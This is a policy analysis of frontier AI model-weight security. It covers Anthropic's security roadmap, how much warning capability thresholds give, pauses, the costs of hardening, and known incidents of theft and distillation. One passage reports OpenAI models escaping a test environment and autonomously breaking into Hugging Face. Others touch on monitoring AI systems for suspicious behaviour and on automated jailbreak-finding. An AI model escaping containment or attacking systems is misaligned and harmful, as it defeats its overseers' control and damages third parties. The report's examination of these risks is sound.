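| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed | Prototype working on Anthropic's live service |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | None | Not yet due |
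| Make a large number of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added on 19 October | Not yet due |

**Choosing the projects.** Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap's earlier wording, lists the candidates for what the company calls "moonshot" projects. They included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, extra protection for the most valuable research methods, a study of whether confidential computing could cover all of model development, and a test of a system in which even Anthropic's own researchers reach models only through a restricted interface. Anthropic chose a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a way of verifying outputs. The candidates it did not choose include several of the problems that the SL5 Task Force and other critics consider slow or neglected, and none has since become a separate published goal.

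The mock-up was meant to show how Anthropic's main work would run under extreme security, and how much productivity the company would lose. It would have isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and equally strict physical security. In the first phase, due on 15 May, staff were to list the components needed and make preliminary estimates of cost and time.

Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months. It wanted to use the people and money for its broad hardening goal, which it expected to improve safety more. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

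Those doubts matter to other developers too, since both RAND's SL5 and the Task Force's draft standard rely on isolated networks. If Anthropic is right, a company that began the work in spring 2026 might not have such a network before 2028, even with a determined effort. But Anthropic formed this view before doing the study, and said it hoped to have a firmer one by the study's end.

In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had reviewed the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls it needed and begun to introduce them. It had done little on physical security because it prioritized other work. It also planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future".

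The October update does not say whether Anthropic still doubts that isolated networks are feasible. Running finished models on them is probably easier than doing research on them, because running a model involves passing requests in and answers out, while researchers constantly need to bring in code and data. The update also omits the loss of productivity and the estimates of cost and time. Those figures would help other developers, since the SL5 Task Force is still planning trials to measure productivity on isolated networks. Anthropic took the goal off the roadmap after the study and has published no new deadline for isolated networks.

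The other project is meant to detect tampering by verifying a model's outputs. An attacker who secretly altered a model after training could sabotage Anthropic's work or use the model for their own ends. Anthropic wanted a way to sign each output so that anyone checking it could trace it to a particular set of weights. If someone had swapped or changed the weights, the outputs would fail the check.

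By October, Anthropic had a prototype that did this on the live service. While building it, the company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one very rare, harmless error. Anthropic had called the technique "provable inference" but renamed it "inference verification" because it decided that other methods could give enough assurance. Verification is a looser standard than proof, but Anthropic counts the goal as fully achieved. The technique would not reveal theft of the weights, because copying them leaves the original model unchanged.

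**Monitoring AI development.** By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for attacks and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. This goal is most relevant to employees with access to the systems that process model weights, whom Anthropic excluded in 2025 from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers.

Monitoring can stop a theft only if someone notices it before the copying is finished, so it works best alongside the limits on outbound data. The goal is also loosely worded. In its policy, Anthropic says it will "achieve" an "eyes on everything" state, but on the roadmap it says only that it is "moving toward" one. Under the roadmap's wording, Anthropic could count having some useful records by January as success.

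The largest goal, broad hardening, is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic wants to make it much harder to steal its model weights or interfere with training. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, which matter more as it builds its own data centres and runs more of its servers directly.

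Anthropic argues that security depends on the weakest link, so a company has to get many small things right. That is a good reason for a long list of measures, but it fits badly with a target of completing most of them. If Anthropic closes 35 of 40 gaps, an attacker can use one of the other five. A target that named the essential measures would fit the argument better.

Anthropic met its early deadlines for choosing projects and verifying outputs but postponed the isolated-network study, which was the work closest to SL5. Postponing it was a reasonable way to reduce immediate risk, but it also shows how urgent work can delay slow work even when the slow work has a deadline.

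### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check whether Anthropic changed its dates because the company publishes a log of every change and keeps the old wording of its goals. They can see, for example, that the date for the isolated-network study changed, and read the reason. They could learn less about the timing of the ASL-3 upgrade.

It is much harder to tell whether the work has made theft more difficult. Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't be sure they have seen the whole hardening list. They also don't know what share counts as a "strong majority". Suppose the list has 40 improvements and Anthropic reports in July 2027 that it has met the goal. It might have completed 26 or 36, and the unfinished ones might be trivial or include the hardest. The additions in October made the goal more ambitious,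 but they also mean that the final result will cover a different list from the original.

Anthropic published a clearer test for one of its goals on misuse, which was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. In October it reported results for eight questions, each put to three versions of the filters that block help with biological weapons. Within one or two days, its automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and tied it in the other. Readers still have to trust Anthropic's account, but they know what it measured. The security projects have no comparable measure, partly because inviting people to attack a company's filters is far safer than publishing the weaknesses in its network.

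All of Anthropic's full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, can read the unredacted roadmap. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, though missing a goal that is not a commitment may not count as a breach. Anthropic must also record missed goals and changes to the roadmap in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. Since July, it has had to share the fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance.

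A risk report must have an outside review only if it covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The November decision leaves it unclear whether this requirement applies yet. Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of models it expects to have, but according to Zinner, it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met it. The trust has also been able to demand a review since April.

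METR has already carried out one review with access to private data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Readers could not have learned of this disagreement from the public report alone. They still could not examine it closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both documents deal with the pace of AI research, not the security of the weights.

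Anthropic may soon let outsiders see more of its security work. It has brought METR, SecureBio and Accenture into the company as evaluators with "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). If that access extends to the unredacted roadmap and the security systems, an evaluator could count the completed improvements and say publicly whether the missing ones matter, without describing them. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including what access they need and how to protect their independence.

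### How others judged the new policy

Williams and Freund, whose assessment the Centre for the Governance of AI published as their own view, disliked the new policy at first. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also pointed out that Anthropic used to start from strong protection and reserve the right to lower it if competitors did less, whereas it now starts from weaker protection and adds more if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

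They became more positive after reading more closely. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Existing protections had not become weaker, and the roadmap's near-term goals were more concrete than ASL-4 had ever been. But they objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested that it could at least promise the roadmap a minimum number of staff or amount of money.

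Such a minimum would have made the May 2026 postponement harder. It is less certain that this would have been an improvement, because Anthropic used the freed resources for security work it thought more urgent. A small protected budget for the slow projects might have preserved most of Anthropic's freedom to redirect resources.

Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks the old safety levels were useful because they forced Anthropic to either do what it had promised, even at great expense, or admit that it had not. Now Anthropic has to make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and it decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He also sees a contradiction in the policy's division between plans and recommendations. If the recommendations describe what it takes to keep people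 safe, then by Anthropic's own account a company that does less is not doing enough.

Anthropic can answer that the recommendations describe what the whole industry needs to do, and that no company can do it alone. This is a fair answer for risks that arise from everyone's models, but a weaker one for theft, because Anthropic's own security largely determines whether someone steals its weights. The better defence is that protecting against state-level attackers may take so much time that Anthropic would fall behind.

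Mowshowitz welcomed parts of the policy, including the mention of SL4 and the recommendation to guard against insiders as senior as the chief executive. His most practical worry was that Anthropic would lose the ability to pause, because it was no longer required to be ready to do so. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it considered it appropriate.

Anthropic can still hold back a model without a policy that forces it to, and it did so in November 2026. Johnson reports that the company postponed the release of a frontier model by six weeks and limited its employees' use of the model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's recent voluntary steps as a start on rules he wants in law. But Anthropic held the model back because its filters against misuse and its monitoring of the model were not yet good enough, and neither a later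 release nor stricter limits on employees would stop a state from copying the weights in the meantime.

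## Whether a threshold gives enough warning

When Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, it was still months away from its hardening deadline and had set no date for stopping state-level attackers. The purpose of a threshold trigger is to prevent this, by warning the developer while there is still time to prepare. It works only if

**warning time ≥ evaluation time + lead time**

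Evaluation time is how long a developer needs to test a model and interpret the results. If a developer has six months of warning and the security upgrade takes three, it finishes the upgrade two months early when evaluation takes one month, but a month late when evaluation takes four.

### Mosca's inequality

Organisations that rely on encryption have a similar problem. A large enough quantum computer would break several common kinds of encryption, and a big organisation needs years to replace them. Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, proposed a test of whether an organisation has enough time. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the years it needs to replace the encryption, and z the years until such a computer exists. If x + y > z, the organisation does not have enough time.

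For example, if x = 7, y = 5 and z = 10, a message sent just before the switch in year 5 has to stay secret until year 12. But an attacker who recorded it can read it in year 10.

Lead time corresponds to y in Mosca's inequality, the time an upgrade takes. His x, the time information must stay secret, matters less for model weights, because a model stolen while it is well below a threshold mostly stays below it, although the thief can improve it somewhat with further training. Research methods are more like encrypted messages recorded now and decrypted later, since a thief can use them years after the theft to build stronger models.

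Mosca's test also relies on a forecast. An organisation compares x + y with its best guess of z, and if the sum is larger, it starts work immediately, without waiting for anyone to build a quantum computer. A developer with a threshold trigger instead waits for test results, which are better evidence than a forecast but leave less time to act.

### A worked example

Estimating warning time requires a measure of ability that grows fairly steadily. The best known is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

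In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software work, were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original data, released in March 2025, had shown them doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026).

Suppose ability doubles every *d* months and a developer starts preparing when a model reaches 1/*k* of the threshold. The model then needs log₂(*k*) more doublings, so

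**warning time = d × log₂(k)**

If the developer starts upgrading at a quarter of the threshold, two doublings remain, which take 7.2 months at the November rate and 14 months at the older one. To have *L* months of warning, a developer has to start at 1/*k* of the threshold, where *k* = 2^(*L*/*d*) and *d* is the doubling time in months.

| Lead time | Start at this fraction of the threshold if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Start at this fraction if it doubles every 7 months |
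|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 1/3 | About 1/2 |
| 24 months | About 1/100 | About 1/11 |
| 36 months | About 1/1,000 | About 1/35 |

These figures leave out evaluation time. At the November rate, every 3.6 months of evaluation doubles *k*, so a 24-month upgrade with a 3.6-month evaluation would have to start at about 1/200.

A threshold might, for example, be set at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The developer would then start a six-month upgrade when its models reached about 50 hours. It would start a 24-month upgrade at about an hour and a half, and a 36-month upgrade at less than ten minutes.

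Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. At the November rate, they would reach 160 hours about nine months later, around August 2027. A developer whose upgrade takes two years should therefore have started in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and few people would have been alarmed by its time horizon, which METR estimates at about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

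The example also shows how quickly the warning time can shrink. In March 2025, a developer planning to start at a quarter of the threshold could have expected 14 months of warning. By November 2026, the same rule gave about half that.

Warning time could shrink further if AI keeps speeding up AI research. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Capability at 1/100 of the threshold would then reach it in about 18 months instead of 24. All future doublings combined would take less than 36 months (3.6 ÷ 0.1), so a 36-month upgrade that began at that point would finish too late for any threshold, however high.

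Nobody knows whether progress will accelerate like this. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He was less sure that progress would keep accelerating after that, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

### Why task length is only a stand-in

No developer's security threshold is a 160-hour time horizon, and biological and research abilities may not grow at the same rate as task length.

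The biological threshold that led to ASL-3 shows how irregular the warning can be. In 2023, Anthropic first thought a model might soon reach it, which was well over a year too early. Its next warning came only 87 days before it released Claude Opus 4.

For research, the main doubt is whether progress on tasks a computer can mark carries over to work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability had sped up since 2024, but cautioned that the same may not be true of tasks whose answers are harder to check.

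*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI reported and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if Naam is right and both measures double every 3.6 months, AI would reach a threshold based on real work about 18 months later than METR's tasks suggest. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure was growing more slowly than the forecasts, which would lengthen the delay.

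This is the best argument that developers have more time than the worked example implies. But it applies less to Anthropic's research threshold, which a company can meet by doubling its pace of progress. Models may be able to double the pace by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the research direction.

Other evidence suggests that very early triggers give less warning than the formula predicts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. In the 160-hour example, the trigger for a 36-month upgrade falls within the easier range. Models could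 pass through that range quickly, leaving the developer with less warning than it had counted on.

The formula also assumes that ability grows smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) warns that abilities relevant to its analysis of misbehaving models might change suddenly as the models get bigger. If a dangerous ability arrived that way, a developer could test every model carefully and still get almost no notice.

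### How long it takes to be sure

Testing a model is fairly quick when the answer is clear. METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, then checks for cheating and technical faults. This typically takes at least one to two weeks. Interpreting the results takes longer when a model is near a threshold. Anthropic still had not settled whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 when it released the model.

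Measurement is also getting harder. In May 2026, METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable because its task set had few tasks that long. In January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. METR has since added harder tasks, but each new set will need replacing if time horizons keep doubling every few months.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which is about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The uncertainty is therefore longer than the entire warning from a trigger at a quarter of the threshold.

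A developer can estimate how fast its models are approaching a threshold more reliably than how close they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates the time people need for each task. The doubling time of the models' time horizons never changed by more than 10 per cent, but one plausible kind of error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizons are 2.3 times as long as estimated, a developer has about four months less than it thinks before its models reach the threshold.

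Developers can allow for this by setting their tests to trigger before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy did so, with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute and a test after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model would narrowly miss the trigger at one test and have four times the effective compute by the next, leaving a margin of only 1.5-fold (6 ÷ 4). At the 35-fold yearly progress that Anthropic later estimated for 2018 to 2024, models would use up that margin in about six weeks, and even the full sixfold margin in about six months.

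Anthropic's current policy has no numerical margin. METR describes the policy's threshold for automated research as an early warning, which is reasonable because AI could double the pace of research well before it replaces the researchers. But Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 at that threshold, so a developer following this recommendation would already need that security in place when the warning came.

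Outside reviewers take longer still. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR's next review appeared on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months (about one doubling) earlier.

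Outsiders also have to rely on results from older models. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and Axios reported on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. A developer can test its internal models, so its own trigger need not be delayed, but a government or chip supplier that relied on public results would get its warning late. If the internal models were six months ahead, the 7.2 months of warning in the worked example would shrink to about five weeks.

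### How much warning the research threshold gave

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it already expected AI to speed up research. Its roadmap says AI might automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", but the company decided it had met its threshold before the end of 2026.

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic introduces the roadmap |
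| 15 July 2026 | Anthropic has models that METR later thinks may have crossed the threshold |
| Early November 2026 | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based partly on future models |
| As soon as early 2027 | Anthropic's roadmap forecast for automated or dramatically faster research |
| 1 July 2027 | Anthropic's broad hardening goal is due |
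| 2028 or 2029 | The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 |

Anthropic had about eight and a half months of warning before its November decision, counting from the introduction of the roadmap. If METR's suspicion about the July models is correct, it had less than five months. According to Zinner, the explicit notice to investors came only about a week before the decision. All three periods were too short for an upgrade that takes two years.

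Anthropic's own dates don't solve the problem either. Its hardening goal falls nearly eight months after the November decision, and at the November rate, time horizons would grow more than fourfold in that time. By the start of 2028, the earliest date in the SL5 Task Force's plan, they would have grown about 14-fold.

The gap may be smaller than the table suggests, because Anthropic based its decision on what it expected of future models, and METR thought the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But Anthropic has to protect those future models from the day they exist, and its forecast gives little reason to think it will take until 2028 to build them.

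The evidence that Anthropic had met the threshold was also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, near the middle of that range. METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) nevertheless concludes from the public report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

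A threshold based on the rate of progress is especially hard to spot early. Anthropic compares recent progress with the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It can act on expected as well as observed progress, but no one can confirm from results that the rate has doubled until there are enough new models to show it.

Experts did not predict the acceleration either. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial one and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026. A security deadline based on those expectations would probably have been too late as well, so the failure in 2026 is better evidence for starting slow security work early than for choosing fixed dates over thresholds.

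### Setting the trigger earlier

A supporter of thresholds can reply that these problems call for an earlier trigger. Anthropic suggests in its current policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily assessed thresholds, which would require less demanding measures.

For example, Anthropic could have used the checkpoint in its 2025 policy (software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours) to start work on ASL-4 as well as ASL-3. GPT-5 was at the lower end of that range in August 2025, about 15 months before Anthropic's November decision. A trigger at that point would have left enough time for a one-year upgrade but not a two-year one.

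Another candidate is the share of AI research done by AI, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish. By the company's estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This share measures the danger more directly than task length does, but it rose very fast. Even a threshold of 1 per cent would have given at most about nine months' warning before the November decision.

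Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. A developer could therefore get a warning before finishing the model's training.

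But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Epoch AI links the acceleration it found to the 2024 release of reasoning models, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning. A developer that watched only loss might have missed some of that acceleration.

Earlier triggers can work for upgrades that take up to about a year. For slower upgrades, a developer would have to set the trigger so low that its current models have already passed it, so it would have to start immediately, as the critics recommend. It could still use a later threshold to decide when to start applying the strictest rules.

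### Pausing until security is ready

A developer can also make up for a short warning by stopping. If it pauses before a model crosses the threshold, the upgrade can take as long as it needs. The length of the pause is simply the shortfall in the test:

**pause = evaluation time + lead time − warning time**

If the trigger is set at a quarter of the threshold and time horizons grow at the November rate, a six-month upgrade would need no pause as long as evaluation took no more than about five weeks. A 24-month upgrade would need a pause of almost 17 months, plus any evaluation time. OpenAI's pauses over Astra and the Hugging Face break-in lasted only a few weeks but still caused expensive delays to its research. During a 17-month pause, a rival that kept to the November rate would increase its models' time horizon about 25-fold.

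Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Its firmer promises depend on what its competitors do. For example, it promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead.

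Pachocki has suggested that several companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. As Kaplan describes it, the proposal concerns monitoring AI behaviour, not preventing theft. Companies could also require a security level at each limit, but the limit would then have to stay in place until the slowest company had built its protections.

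A pause also has to start in time. If Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, they would have existed for almost four months without the security it recommends by the time a pause began with its November decision. Anthropic could still have stopped training their successors, but it could not have undone a theft during those months.

### Using AI to shorten the security work

The most optimistic reply is that AI will speed up security work as well as research. Anthropic says its automated system for finding jailbreaks did in a day or two what had taken outside testers weeks or months. Finding jailbreaks doesn't protect model weights, but similar systems could look for weaknesses in a company's network.

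In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude had to patch bugs in some of them first. Such proofs have historically taken experts years. Those for one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

This matters for SL5 because RAND's highest levels require software that a developer can trust against very skilled attackers. Rewriting and checking that software was one of the slow jobs in Nevo's national programme, so if AI can do it in months, a developer can start later. But the proofs cover only particular properties. The proofs for one RISC-V library show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proofs don't cover a dishonest employee, a stolen access key or a fault in the chip.

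Any speed-up in security work also has to match the speed-up in AI progress, because the result in the worked example depends on lead time divided by doubling time. When the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, a developer would have had to cut a 24-month upgrade to about 12 months to be no worse off. AI might speed up software work that much, but it has less effect on how long a factory takes to produce chips or a grid operator takes to connect a data centre.

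Suppose an upgrade requires a year of software work and two years of construction, done at the same time. If AI cuts the software work to a month, the upgrade still takes two years. The developer could use the eleven months saved to test the software more thoroughly, but it would have to start construction just as early.

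## What early hardening costs and what waiting risks

Hardening too early slows a developer's research to protect a model that could do little harm, while hardening too late may allow the theft of a dangerous model, which can't be undone. Waiting too long is the far worse mistake if a theft occurs, but a theft may never occur, whereas strict security slows research immediately. Comparing the two requires knowing how much strict security slows a company down and how likely a theft is, and there are no good public figures for either.

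### What strict security costs

Nobody has published a measurement of how much productivity a developer loses at SL4 or SL5. Anthropic has tested real workloads in prototype environments to find out, but has not released the result. RAND says only that SL4 demands "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. The available numbers each cover only one part of the burden. OpenAI's new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored, and about one in twenty Anthropic employees worked in security when the company activated ASL-3.

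RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Their estimates of the costs and benefits of these measures varied widely.

Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. If about 1,000 people work with the weights, as Dean assumed for the leading companies in 2024, a cut to 30 would mean that 97% of them lose access. RAND thinks companies could considerably reduce this trade-off between security and access with software that lets researchers use a model but not copy it.

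The experts also hotly debated limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some called such limits extremely useful and said they barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The two sides may have had different limits in mind, since a limit of ten megabits per second leaves staff twenty times as much capacity as one of half a megabit.

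Agreement was stronger on which measures belong at each level than on which matter most. This makes strict security more expensive, because a company that doesn't know which measures it can safely omit has to pay for all of them.

The shortage of security staff is another constraint. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a collection of podcast interviews, Holden Karnofsky said that demand for security specialists far exceeded supply. If several companies respond to the same warning at once, they will compete for the same people. A company that hires earlier pays salaries for longer but has a better chance of filling the jobs.

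If SL5 rules out training across several sites, as the SL5 Task Force fears it might, a company would also have to get all the electricity for a training run at one site.

RAND doesn't price individual measures, so any ranking is partly a judgment. This one runs roughly from the cheapest and easiest to undo to the most expensive and hardest:

| Measure | Main cost | How easily a company can undo it |
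|---|---|---|
| Offline storage for old copies of models, with an alarm on retrieval | A wait of several hours for anyone who needs a copy | Easily |
| Limits on outbound data | Small for a loose limit, severe for a very tight one | Easily, by raising the limit |
| Copy-resistant software for using the weights; direct access for fewer people | New tools; less freedom to experiment | Fairly easily, by restoring permissions |
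| Limits on travel and remote work | Little money, but possible resignations and harder recruitment | Easily for the rules, but former staff may not return |
| Separate research groups that cannot share their methods | Missed chances to combine ideas | Easily for the rules, but the lost research time is gone |
| Isolated network for research | Rebuilt tools; slow transfer of code and data | With difficulty, once all the work depends on it |
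| Shielded buildings and custom chips | Large sums, committed years ahead | Hardly at all |

In the 80,000 Hours collection, Nova DasSarma, who works on computer security, suggests the first item in the table. A company that adopts it too early loses almost nothing. Buildings are at the other end of the table, but they have little effect on researchers until the company applies the strict rules inside them. The case for waiting is strongest for the measures in between that disrupt research every day, such as dividing research into separate groups.

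Starting early also lets a company make its mistakes while the consequences are small. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours that running the company's full safety process on Claude 3 felt a little silly, because he was confident the model was not catastrophically dangerous, but he thought the practice would help later, when errors would be more serious. Joseph was talking about the policy as a whole, but the point seems at least as true of security, where Anthropic expected its first attempt at ASL-3 to be imperfect.

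### What attackers have taken so far

As of early December 2026, no one is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private. The nearest cases are the Meta and Mistral leaks. The other documented incidents involve trade secrets, break-ins or the copying of a model's behaviour.

| Date | Target | What happened | How certain is the attribution? |
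|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Google | An employee took more than 2,000 pages about AI chips and data centres | A court convicted him of theft, but a judge found too little evidence of intent to help China's government |
| 2023 and January 2024 | Meta and Mistral | Model weights leaked | RAND cites press reports of both leaks |
| Since at least late 2024 | Several US developers | Chinese companies used the answers of American models to train their own | US agencies name six companies and think the Chinese government probably knew |
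| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI's models broke in during a test | OpenAI confirmed it |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Three researchers from Hacktron broke in with the help of an Anthropic model | News reports identify the firm |

The Google case is the best documented. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded the pages to his personal Google Cloud account over about a year. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, 22 months after the thefts began.

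In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. A judge threw out the espionage convictions in August but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. In the ruling, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

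An employee with no proven link to a spy agency committed the clearest theft from a frontier developer, and he didn't take any weights. Stopping him would not have required SL5. Level 3 of RAND's scale for protecting research methods includes software that looks for confidential files leaving the company and for unusual behaviour by employees. The case is a good reason to introduce such measures quickly, but it provides little evidence on whether developers need shielded buildings.

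The record is also bound to be incomplete, because skilled spies try to avoid detection. Sella Nevo described an example in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. In an operation that began in 2019, attackers hid a backdoor in software updates from the company SolarWinds, and 18,000 organisations installed them. The attackers, who probably worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service, then chose more than 200 of those organisations to exploit, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Their access went undetected for about 14 months. If a state had broken into an AI developer in October 2025 and stayed hidden for as long, the public would only be learning of it now.

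The July 2026 break-in shows another way that attribution depends on luck. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. The models had broken out of a testing environment, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI had good reason to admit responsibility, which a spy agency would lack.

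### Copying through ordinary access

The largest known campaign to extract value from American models used distillation rather than breaking in to steal weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens in millions of requests. The agencies say distillation was at the core of how these companies developed their models.

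The companies sent their requests through the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers. They also used a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get round regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Much of this broke the American companies' terms of use, so it was unauthorised access of a kind, but it yielded only the models' answers, not their weights.

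The agencies do not publish the evidence behind these findings, and at least one detail is puzzling. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models, but they don't say so. They are also less sure of the Chinese government's role than of the companies', saying only that it was "likely" aware.

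Weight security does almost nothing against this kind of copying, so the agencies recommend that developers instead look for suspicious accounts and usage patterns, subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, and share information with each other. Developers can do this without new buildings, so they don't need to wait for a threshold or a distant deadline.

Some cases are harder to classify. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

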